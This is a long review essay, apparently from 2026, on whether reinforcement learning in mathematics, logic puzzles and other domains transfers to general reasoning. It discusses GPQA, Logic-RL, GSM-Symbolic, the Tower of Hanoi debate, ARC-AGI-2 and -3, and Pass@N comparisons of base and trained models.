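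The science scores are harder to interpret. Before training, the model scored between 8% and 11% on GPQA, whose questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing, so the apparent gain of 9 points may mean only that the model gave readable answers more often. It scored 36.9% after science training and 29.2% after training on the mixed puzzles, and some of those gains probably have the same cause.

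The mathematics scores also depend on the evaluation. All four copies started from the same model, yet their first recorded scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. The mathematics-trained copy finished at 66.3% in the training logs, but the score for training on mathematics alone is 82.8% in a later comparison in the same paper. Differences of a few points between training domains therefore mean little, but the gap between 30% and 98% on logic is much too large to dismiss on these grounds.

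Yang and colleagues then trained models in two domains, one after the other. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on science, but fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8% on science. Both stages used GRPO, in which a model learns from its own outputs, so this kind of learning does not reliably prevent forgetting. Training on mathematics, science and logic together worked better than most sequences. It raised the logic score to 95.4%, from 88.1% with logic alone, but lowered the mathematics score by about 2 points. The conflicts between domains that lead some developers to train separate specialist models were therefore mild here, though the training run was tiny by those developers' standards.

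### The results by source and target

The table below shows changes in percentage points after reinforcement learning. "Own" marks a score in the training domain, and a dash means the study did not test the pair or gives no separate figure for it.

| Study and training domain | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic and puzzles | Law, finance, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues: mathematics | +26.1 (own) | +10.9 | +15.1 | – | +2.6 (healthcare exams) |
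| *Breaking Barriers*, published models: mathematics | +2.2 (own) | +4.8 | – | – | −0.3 (with code models) |
| *Breaking Barriers*, published models: code | +15.4 | +9.5 (own) | – | – | −0.3 (with mathematics models) |
| *Breaking Barriers*, own training: mathematics | Up (own) | Up | – | – | Down |
| *Breaking Barriers*, own training: knowledge-intensive | Up | No clear change | – | – | Down (own) |
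| Cheng and colleagues: other domains | Up | Up | Up | Little change | – |
| Yang and colleagues: mathematics | +25.7 (own) | – | +9.0 | Logic +9.0, puzzles +3.8 | – |
| Yang and colleagues: science | +20.8 | – | +27.3 (own) | Logic +3.6, puzzles +2.3 | – |
| Yang and colleagues: logic | +24.2 | – | +13.4 | Logic +76.6 (own), puzzles +3.4 | – |
| Yang and colleagues: puzzles | +18.2 | – | +18.5 | Logic +12.8, puzzles +26.7 (own) | – |

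The outcome depends at least as much on the target domain as on the training domain. Performance in mathematics improves in every row, whatever the training domain, so transfer into mathematics is weak evidence of a general skill. Transfer out of mathematics is a better test. It is clearest for code and science, which is enough to reject the strictest form of minimal generalisation. It is weak for logic puzzles and close to zero for law, finance and medicine, where option A in Barber's survey would require substantial gains.

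If reinforcement learning in one domain mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has from pretraining, transfer should be strongest to domains that pretraining covered heavily, even if they look unrelated to the training domain. Law and medicine are a problem for this explanation, since people have written a great deal about both. Perhaps a model can already recall most of what it knows about them without a long chain of thought, or perhaps small models know too little for better reasoning to help. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments with much larger models to distinguish between these possibilities.

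They would also have to account for answers the scoring program cannot read. They could teach the base model each benchmark's answer format with a few hundred easy questions before measuring its starting score, or they could report the number of unreadable answers before and after training. Either would show how much of the jump on the planning benchmark, from 10.7% to 65.4%, came from better planning.

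## What training on logic puzzles carries over to

Logic puzzles require almost no outside knowledge, so training on them should show most clearly whether reinforcement learning can teach a general logical skill. Several groups have trained models this way, and most found gains in mathematics. But training on one kind of puzzle often does little to improve performance on other kinds, which is hard to explain if the models are learning logic in general.

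### How a program makes and grades puzzles

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

Suppose Zoey is a knight. Her statement is then true, so Oliver is a knave. Both halves of Oliver's statement ("Oliver is a knight" and "Zoey is a knave") are then false, which makes his statement true, because an "if and only if" statement is true when its halves are both true or both false. A knave can't tell the truth, so Zoey must be a knave. Her statement is therefore false, and Oliver is a knight. Both halves of his statement are then true, so the statement is true, as a knight's must be.

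A program can write thousands of these puzzles by filling in sentence templates and keeping only the puzzles with exactly one solution. A puzzle with *n* people has 2^*n* possible answers, so the program has to check only 256 for eight people. Xie and colleagues controlled the difficulty by varying the number of people (two to eight) and the number of logical operations in a statement (one to four).

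The program graded each attempt by comparing the model's answer with the stored solution. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. The model also gained or lost a point depending on its format. Under early versions of these rules, the model skipped the reasoning or guessed repeatedly, so the researchers tightened them.

### Gains in mathematics

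Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 knights and knaves puzzles with three to seven people. Its average accuracy on this type of puzzle rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, which it had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%. The model also improved by 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and by 38% on the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), an easier contest. These gains are relative, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as a 125% improvement.

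The researchers also tested whether the model had memorised its training puzzles by changing one person's statement or the order of the statements. Their memorisation score is the accuracy on the original puzzles multiplied by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after the change. For example, a model gets 0.30 if it solves 90% of the original puzzles and fails a third of those after the change. Reinforcement learning improved test accuracy with little or no rise in this score. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers raised the score quickly and improved test accuracy only slightly.

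In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 35 types of puzzle, including Sudoku and ciphers. They capped the difficulty at a level R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could solve at least once in ten attempts. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 16,000 puzzles and the 32-billion-parameter model on about 33,000. The table compares their scores (in percent) with those of the base models and Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions.

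| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.3 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| 7B trained on puzzles | 10.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 32B base | 4.5 | 68.6 | 45.0 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 10.0 | 82.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B trained on puzzles | 19.6 | 82.0 | 57.5 |

Base models often lose points for formatting, which may explain part of the large gains over them, so the instruction-tuned versions are a better comparison. The larger puzzle-trained model does no better than its instruction-tuned counterpart on two of the three tests, but beats it on the AIME by about three problems out of 30. Matching those models without training on any mathematics problems is still an achievement, although several of the puzzle types, such as the Game of 24, are arithmetic exercises.

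Liu and colleagues also added 17,000 puzzles to a mixture of mathematics and code, keeping the number of training steps the same. The score on BBEH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, rose from 18.5% to 28.6%. Outside logic the gains were small: 1.3 points on the AIME, 1.2 on LiveCodeBench and 2.3 on GPQA-Diamond. The mathematics and code scores didn't fall even though the puzzles displaced some practice in those subjects, but differences this small could easily be noise.

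*Enigmata* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, describes 36 types of puzzle, 30 of which have a program that generates new examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on them beat OpenAI's o1 on the project's own puzzle benchmark and scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI. The paper also reports that the model generalised well to mathematics. But mathematics made up half of the training problems, both in fine-tuning on R1's solutions and in reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the puzzles contributed.

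Some of the puzzles were also faulty. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) removed Enigmata's crosswords because they contained made-up filler letters. It reports that the verifiers for two other puzzle types accepted only one stored solution, even when others were valid. Training on those puzzles would have penalised some correct reasoning.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four types of grid puzzle in two stages, with no mathematics in either. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions by a DeepSeek reasoning model, then practised with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 9.4% to 27.0% after imitation, but only to 29.6% after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating the DeepSeek model's puzzle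 solutions. The OLMo model may also have picked up habits from them that the DeepSeek model had learned from mathematics.

### Transfer from one puzzle to another

In the experiments described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that training on knights and knaves raised scores on a mixed set of other puzzles by only 3.4 points. Other studies have found similarly weak transfer between puzzles.

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 problem generators and used it to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on one category of problem. Training on games raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 45.6%, but training on algebra raised accuracy on games only from 8.4% to 9.2%, and training on logic lowered it to 7.6%.

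Practice on games raised accuracy on an unfamiliar game only from 0% to 3.3%. Since the model had barely learned to play games, game-playing skill is unlikely to explain its gain of almost 22 points in algebra. However, many of the games present a board as text, which even the strongest models found difficult at the time, so a 3-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to show any transfer to them.

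The same paper reports that training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry raised one model's score on MATH, a standard benchmark, from 48.5% to 58.2%. Because that training was in mathematics, the gain isn't evidence about the effects of training on logic puzzles.

In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), training a model that works with images on one type of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, improved that type but made the model worse at the others. Training on a mixture improved all of them. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), a mixture worked better for Sudoku and Zebra puzzles, while separate training worked better for knights-and-knaves puzzles and magic squares. Mixed training makes a model good at more puzzles, but these results do not show that it learns a single skill that applies to all of them.

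Results from Liu and colleagues' puzzle-trained models give some evidence that transfer depends on model size. On BBEH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.0%, below the 12.4% of its instruction-tuned counterpart. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 25.5%, above its counterpart's 17.5%. These scores only partly measure transfer, because Liu and colleagues modelled some of their training puzzles on BBEH tasks.

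A model can also translate a puzzle into formal constraints and leave the deduction to a solver, a program that searches for a solution. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to do this with reinforcement learning on yes-or-no puzzles. They report substantial improvement on Enigmata puzzles, where the model has to construct an answer. Here the skill that carries over is translation, which is much the same for any puzzle with clear rules.

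### Causal reasoning and false theorems

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines when this kind of training generalises. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables and how they affect one another, then asks for a probability. The three types of problem ask what an observation implies (association), what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value (intervention), or what would have happened if a variable had been different (counterfactual). The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 problems of one type and tested them on all three.

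Reinforcement learning generalised to the other question types better than SFT, but only in the two larger models. The smallest model rarely reasoned correctly before training, and afterwards it stated answers without reasoning. Even in the larger models, reinforcement learning did not beat SFT when both training and testing used counterfactual questions, which were also very hard for the models before training. This fits how GRPO works, since a model learns nothing from problems it always fails.

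The main comparison, between reinforcement learning and SFT, is uneven because the SFT models learned to give the probability without any reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model that was asked to reason, with no further training, beat the SFT model of the same size. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from using more inference compute. The three question types are also closely related, so success on them is much weaker evidence for general reasoning than a gain in law would be.

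In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to disprove false mathematical claims, which they made by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, if a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly, its limit is continuous. Without the word "uniformly", the claim is false, and the functions *xⁿ* on the interval from 0 to 1 are a counterexample. A program checks whether the model's example meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion.

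The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 false claims with SFT, then on about 3,500 others with reinforcement learning. SFT alone taught the model to produce counterexamples whether or not a claim was false. When shown true theorems in the training format, it recognised none as true, down from 27% before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples raised this to 66%, even though every training claim was false. The researchers think the model learned to decline when unsure because declining to answer scored no worse than giving a wrong example.

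Scores on standard mathematics benchmarks also rose:

| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83% | 82% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Zouak and colleagues attribute part of the gain on MATH-500 to formatting, because the original model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Of the 52-point gain, 42 points came with supervised fine-tuning, which did not improve the GSM8K score. They consider the 5-point gain on GSM8K a better measure of reasoning, because the original model already formatted those answers correctly. Disproving theorems is also mathematics, so even the GSM8K gain is not transfer to another domain.

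### Why puzzles help mathematics more than the reverse

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on knights and knaves puzzles improved performance in mathematics far more than training on mathematics improved performance in logic. Their explanation was that almost any practice in reasoning helps a model use the mathematics it learned in pretraining. Pretraining data contains far fewer worked solutions to unusual puzzles, so a model trained to reason about mathematics has less knowledge to apply to them. This would explain why a model that is still bad at games can get much better at algebra.

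Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that mathematical knowledge is not enough to solve logic puzzles. Two 7-billion-parameter models specialised in mathematics solved 8% and 10% of the knights-and-knaves puzzles, compared with 14% for a general Qwen2.5 base model. The models had different starting points, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Another explanation is that puzzles teach patience and checking rather than logic. Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label the steps in their model's solutions to olympiad problems. The average number of checks per solution rose from 0.1 to 4.0 after the model imitated puzzle solutions, and to 5.6 after reinforcement learning. Backtracking appeared after imitation, but reinforcement learning then reduced it by 80%.

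The researchers restored the backtracking by adding a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The model then solved 36% of hard olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 29%. But 21 of the 24 successful attempts on problems that only this version solved contained none of the backtracking patterns the researchers looked for, so backtracking probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

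Longer responses are not necessarily more accurate. Xie and colleagues describe one training run in which accuracy rose while responses got shorter, and another in which responses got longer without becoming more accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested Qwen2.5 models on Reasoning Gym tasks. Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate but did not reliably make their final answers depend more on the written reasoning. A model may therefore write more checks of its work without using them to reach its answer.

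Checking also does not explain the asymmetry by itself. Mathematics training encourages checking too, as seen with R1-Zero, so it should help with puzzles about as much as puzzle training helps with mathematics. The explanation is more plausible when combined with pretraining, because checking is most useful when the model already has the knowledge to correct the errors it finds.

Format probably explains much of the gain wherever the starting model scores unusually low, as on MATH-500. It does not explain well why the 32-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained beat an instruction-tuned model on the AIME.

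### Controls with random or format-only rewards

To separate these explanations, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same puzzles for the same number of steps, rewarding one for correct solutions, one for any answer in the required form, and one at random. If mathematics accuracy rose from 40% to 64% with rewards for correct solutions and to 60% with format-only rewards, at most 4 of the 24 points would depend on solving the puzzles. If random rewards worked almost as well, most of the gain would not depend on learning to reason or to follow the format.

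Xie, Liu, Stojanovski, Maniparambil and their colleagues mainly compare trained models with their starting models or other existing models, which does not rule out these possibilities. Reasoning Gym's training included a separate reward for format, worth up to 0.2 compared with 1.0 for a correct answer, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early rise in reward to it. Zouak and colleagues' comparison between GSM8K and MATH-500 comes closest to controlling for format, but the control is incomplete because SFT taught the model about counterexamples as well as format. In a separate test with true theorems, the original model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62% of questions, so some of the gains may come from learning to finish within the token limit.

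A format-only control would not show whether puzzle training teaches a general habit of checking or mainly helps the model use mathematics it learned in pretraining. To test this, researchers could give the puzzle-trained model ordinary mathematics problems, along with problems that need about as many steps but use a newly invented system of rules, explained in full in the prompt. A general habit of checking should raise both scores, while better use of known mathematics should mainly raise the score on ordinary mathematics.

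## How models do on altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can also test an already trained model for general reasoning by altering the problems it is given. A model that follows logical form should solve a word problem about Maya's 12 boxes of pencils as reliably as the same problem about Omar's 17 crates of lemons, even if the problem mentions the colour of the crates. On longer problems, its accuracy should fall only as much as expected from occasional mistakes over more steps. Harder tests require the model to apply rules that are new to it.

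In 2024 and 2025, models failed many tests that used altered or unfamiliar problems. The leading models have since passed several of the best-known tests, but it is less clear why they improved, because developers can train models on similar problems.

### New names, numbers and distractions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Performance fell most, by up to 65%, when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as that five of the pencils are shorter than the rest. They concluded that models copy reasoning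 steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

They also took the variation in scores as a sign of fragility, but random slips could explain it. Across 50 sets of 100 problems, Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. A model that followed each problem's form perfectly would score the same on every set, because it would get all 50 versions of a problem right or all of them wrong. But if a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets will typically differ by about 16 points. The spread therefore doesn't show that particular names or numbers confused the models.

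Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid, and this explained half of these eight cases. Mistakes in multiplying larger numbers are arithmetic errors rather than failures of logic. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any other prompt format the researchers tried, including one that asked for a short Python program. A small drop could still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect it reliably. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

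*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems with seven kinds of change, including distractions, at increasing severity. Adding irrelevant material caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Stronger models also handled most changes to format and wording.

The failure on school word problems therefore seems mostly confined to weaker models. It may not have disappeared, since in 2026 Nezhurina and colleagues still found large swings in reasoning models' accuracy on simple problems. The GSM-Symbolic templates have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them.

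### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that require increasingly long solutions. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Giving them the algorithm didn't meaningfully improve their results on Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle with much shorter solutions.

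A model's success rate can collapse as a puzzle grows even if its reasoning stays the same. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, whatever the number of disks, and never recovers from a mistake. It will solve 8 disks (255 moves) in 0.999^255, or 77%, of attempts, 10 disks (1,023 moves) in 36%, and 12 disks (4,095 moves) in under 2%.

Apple also found that models used fewer tokens beyond the point of collapse, which is harder to explain this way because a model that kept following the procedure would need more. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes one interpretation, that the models implicitly recognised they couldn't finish and reduced their effort.

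*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. That exceeds the context window of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested. When asked instead for a program that prints the solution, four models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could work it out themselves, because the program is a standard exercise in programming courses.

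The other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's partner unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Apple's researchers replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Even a model that got one move in five wrong would finish 11 moves about 9% of the time, so small slips can't explain a collapse there. The models must have been choosing bad moves. The number of pairs was not the obstacle, though. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable versions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. With a large enough boat, the same few crossings repeat, whereas the three-pair puzzle requires some search.

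Tests from 2026 still found limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply when the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of. To find where models go wrong, *LEAD* (2026) gave them the best strategy and had them write down each move and the resulting position. This record distinguishes a wrong move from a right move followed by an incorrect update of the board.

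*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) is closer to a test of pure logic. Seven open models had to decide whether any assignment of true and false could satisfy a list of conditions, and each list appeared in six wordings. Models could inflate their scores by answering "yes" too often, so the researchers also required an assignment that worked, which a program checked. One model often ran past its output limit, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong, so the dispute over whether failures come from output length or weak logic applies here too.

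Sébastien Bubeck has said that models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have the problem Apple reported. The result for GPT-5 Pro is consistent with this, because GPT-5 Pro is older. Anyone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra could check his statement by giving it a few thousand puzzles, preferably requiring it to write out the moves without using code.

### Methods and tasks outside the training data

A longer puzzle is unfamiliar only in its size. *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark from 2025, separates three ways in which a problem can differ from those a model trained on. It may be a more complex problem of a known type, it may require the model to combine methods it learned separately, or it may require a new approach because the familiar one no longer works well. After training on generated problems, Qwen models did considerably better on more complex problems, but only a little better on those that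 combined methods and hardly any better on those that required a new approach.

This pattern fits partial transfer, but it does not establish a permanent limit on language models. *ARC Prize 2026* mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude (Faisal, 2026). The problem had been open since 1859, so the proof almost certainly needed more than a known method applied to a bigger case. However, it does not replicate *OMEGA*, because Alpöge contributed to the work and a single success doesn't show how often a model finds a new approach when it needs one.

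For most models, outsiders can only guess which problems are new. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, so they knew everything the models had seen. They then varied the task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the question. Chain of thought, which they called a "brittle mirage", worked on problems like those in training and broke down as the problems became less similar.

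This result is good evidence that writing out steps is not enough to make a model reason generally. It is weaker evidence about models trained on a large share of everything people have written, because training on a single artificial world doesn't reward a model for learning anything that applies outside it. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a leading model, so the nearest substitute is to write problems so unusual that they are unlikely to appear in any training data.

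### Grids with hidden rules

François Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the most prominent attempt to test models on unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule and requires only early childhood knowledge, such as what an object is. The rules in ARC-AGI-2 have more steps, and people take about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

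OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by that December, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's results table lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

Chollet and colleagues believe that training on similar tasks explains part of the rise. ARC grids reach a model as arrays of digits, and the test prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which colour each digit stands for. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. That material doesn't include the hidden tasks, but they resemble the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit this resemblance. The developer could have a model invent millions of new tasks, solve them and check the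 solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. A hidden test task would then be close to something the model had already practised.

The colour code proves exposure, but Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped. Other results show that a system can do well on these grids without reasoning generally. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters and no language pretraining, scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than o3's score, although perhaps not on the same set of tasks, and the network can only solve grid puzzles. Faisal reports that an offline system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private tasks in the 2026 competition, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Competitors build these systems specifically for ARC, so near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2 no longer distinguish a general reasoner from a specialist.

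### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 board in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. To make preparation harder, the designers published 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and gave the hidden games different mechanics. To check for novelty, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

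The score measures how quickly a player learns. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others very fast. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level just before the cutoff would score around 4%. The first scores were all below 1%, which meant that leading models were failing almost every level.

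The mistakes looked like those a sceptic would predict. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about key combinations was probably the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions on a ball and paddle that the game didn't have.

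Scores rose quickly over the next six months, as the table shows. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setups use features from the model's developer to preserve more of its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Best result with other setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
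| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard score for Fable 5.2 comes from Faisal's December article; Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter had given 79% in November.

It is debatable which column is the better measure. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Accepting those settings seems right for comparisons with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With its memory preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort ARC Prize tried. Its lower scores in the standard setup therefore seem to come much more from losing track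 of what it had worked out than from being unable to work it out.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures something that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% and 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's games in the standard setup.

### Training for the test

Opus 5 was also the first of Anthropic's models developed after the ARC-AGI-3 games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a second test that casts some doubt on how general its improvement was. The test, Witness, is a private set of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had been much further apart on ARC-AGI-2, where Kimi K3 scored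 60.4%, 30 points below Opus 5.

In one of Ning's games, which had common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it recognised the game rather than learning the rules by playing. In another, with a less familiar combination of rules, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC games despite trailing far behind overall. Kamradt is right that two games can't settle the question. The gap between the overall gains is better evidence, though Opus 5 did improve on Witness as a whole.

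Hand-written software can greatly raise a model's score on one of these games without helping it on another. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one public game without help and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around three other games. On a different public game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

Even so, memorisation cannot explain GPT-6.2 Astra's near-perfect scores on 55 hidden games with mechanics that rarely appear in the public ones. Whatever it was trained on, the model can now learn the rules of a game it hasn't seen, which Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" account would not predict.

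Astra's score is much weaker evidence about transfer between domains. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of synthetic puzzle games, the success comes from training breadth, whereas the same score would be some of the strongest evidence yet for general reasoning if OpenAI had trained it only on mathematics and code. Developers could publish how much game-like material they used in training without revealing the material. They could also train one version of a model without game-like material and report how far the score falls.

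Without such disclosures, the most informative score on any new test is the first one, recorded before developers have seen the format. GPT-5.4 and its rivals failed ARC-AGI-3 when it was new, although they were already good at mathematics and code. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. If the models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 start near zero again, their skill at its games was narrower than it looked. A high score in the first week would be much harder to attribute to practice.

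## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or selects existing ones

Training on logic puzzles improved a model's mathematics, most likely because the model already had the mathematical skills and began to use them. If reinforcement learning always works this way, its gains are limited by the skills a model acquired in pretraining. More reinforcement learning could take a model past that limit if it can also teach skills the base model lacked.

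*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of reinforcement learning. Training improves efficiency on a problem if the base model can already solve it and the trained model solves it more reliably. Training expands capability if the trained model solves a problem that the base model would never solve in any number of attempts. Sampling cannot confirm expansion, because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability. Researchers instead compare Pass@N at a few hundred or a thousand attempts.

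### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using both published and newly trained models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

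An example with two problems shows how the curves cross. Suppose a base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and zero. Average Pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.40. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its average Pass@256 is about 0.997. The trained model never solves the second problem, so its average can't exceed 0.5 however many attempts it gets. The base model has the higher average from seven attempts onward.

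If the second rate fell to 0.1% instead of zero, the trained model would still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. The test therefore can't easily distinguish a lost skill from one the model rarely uses.

In one run, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
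| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

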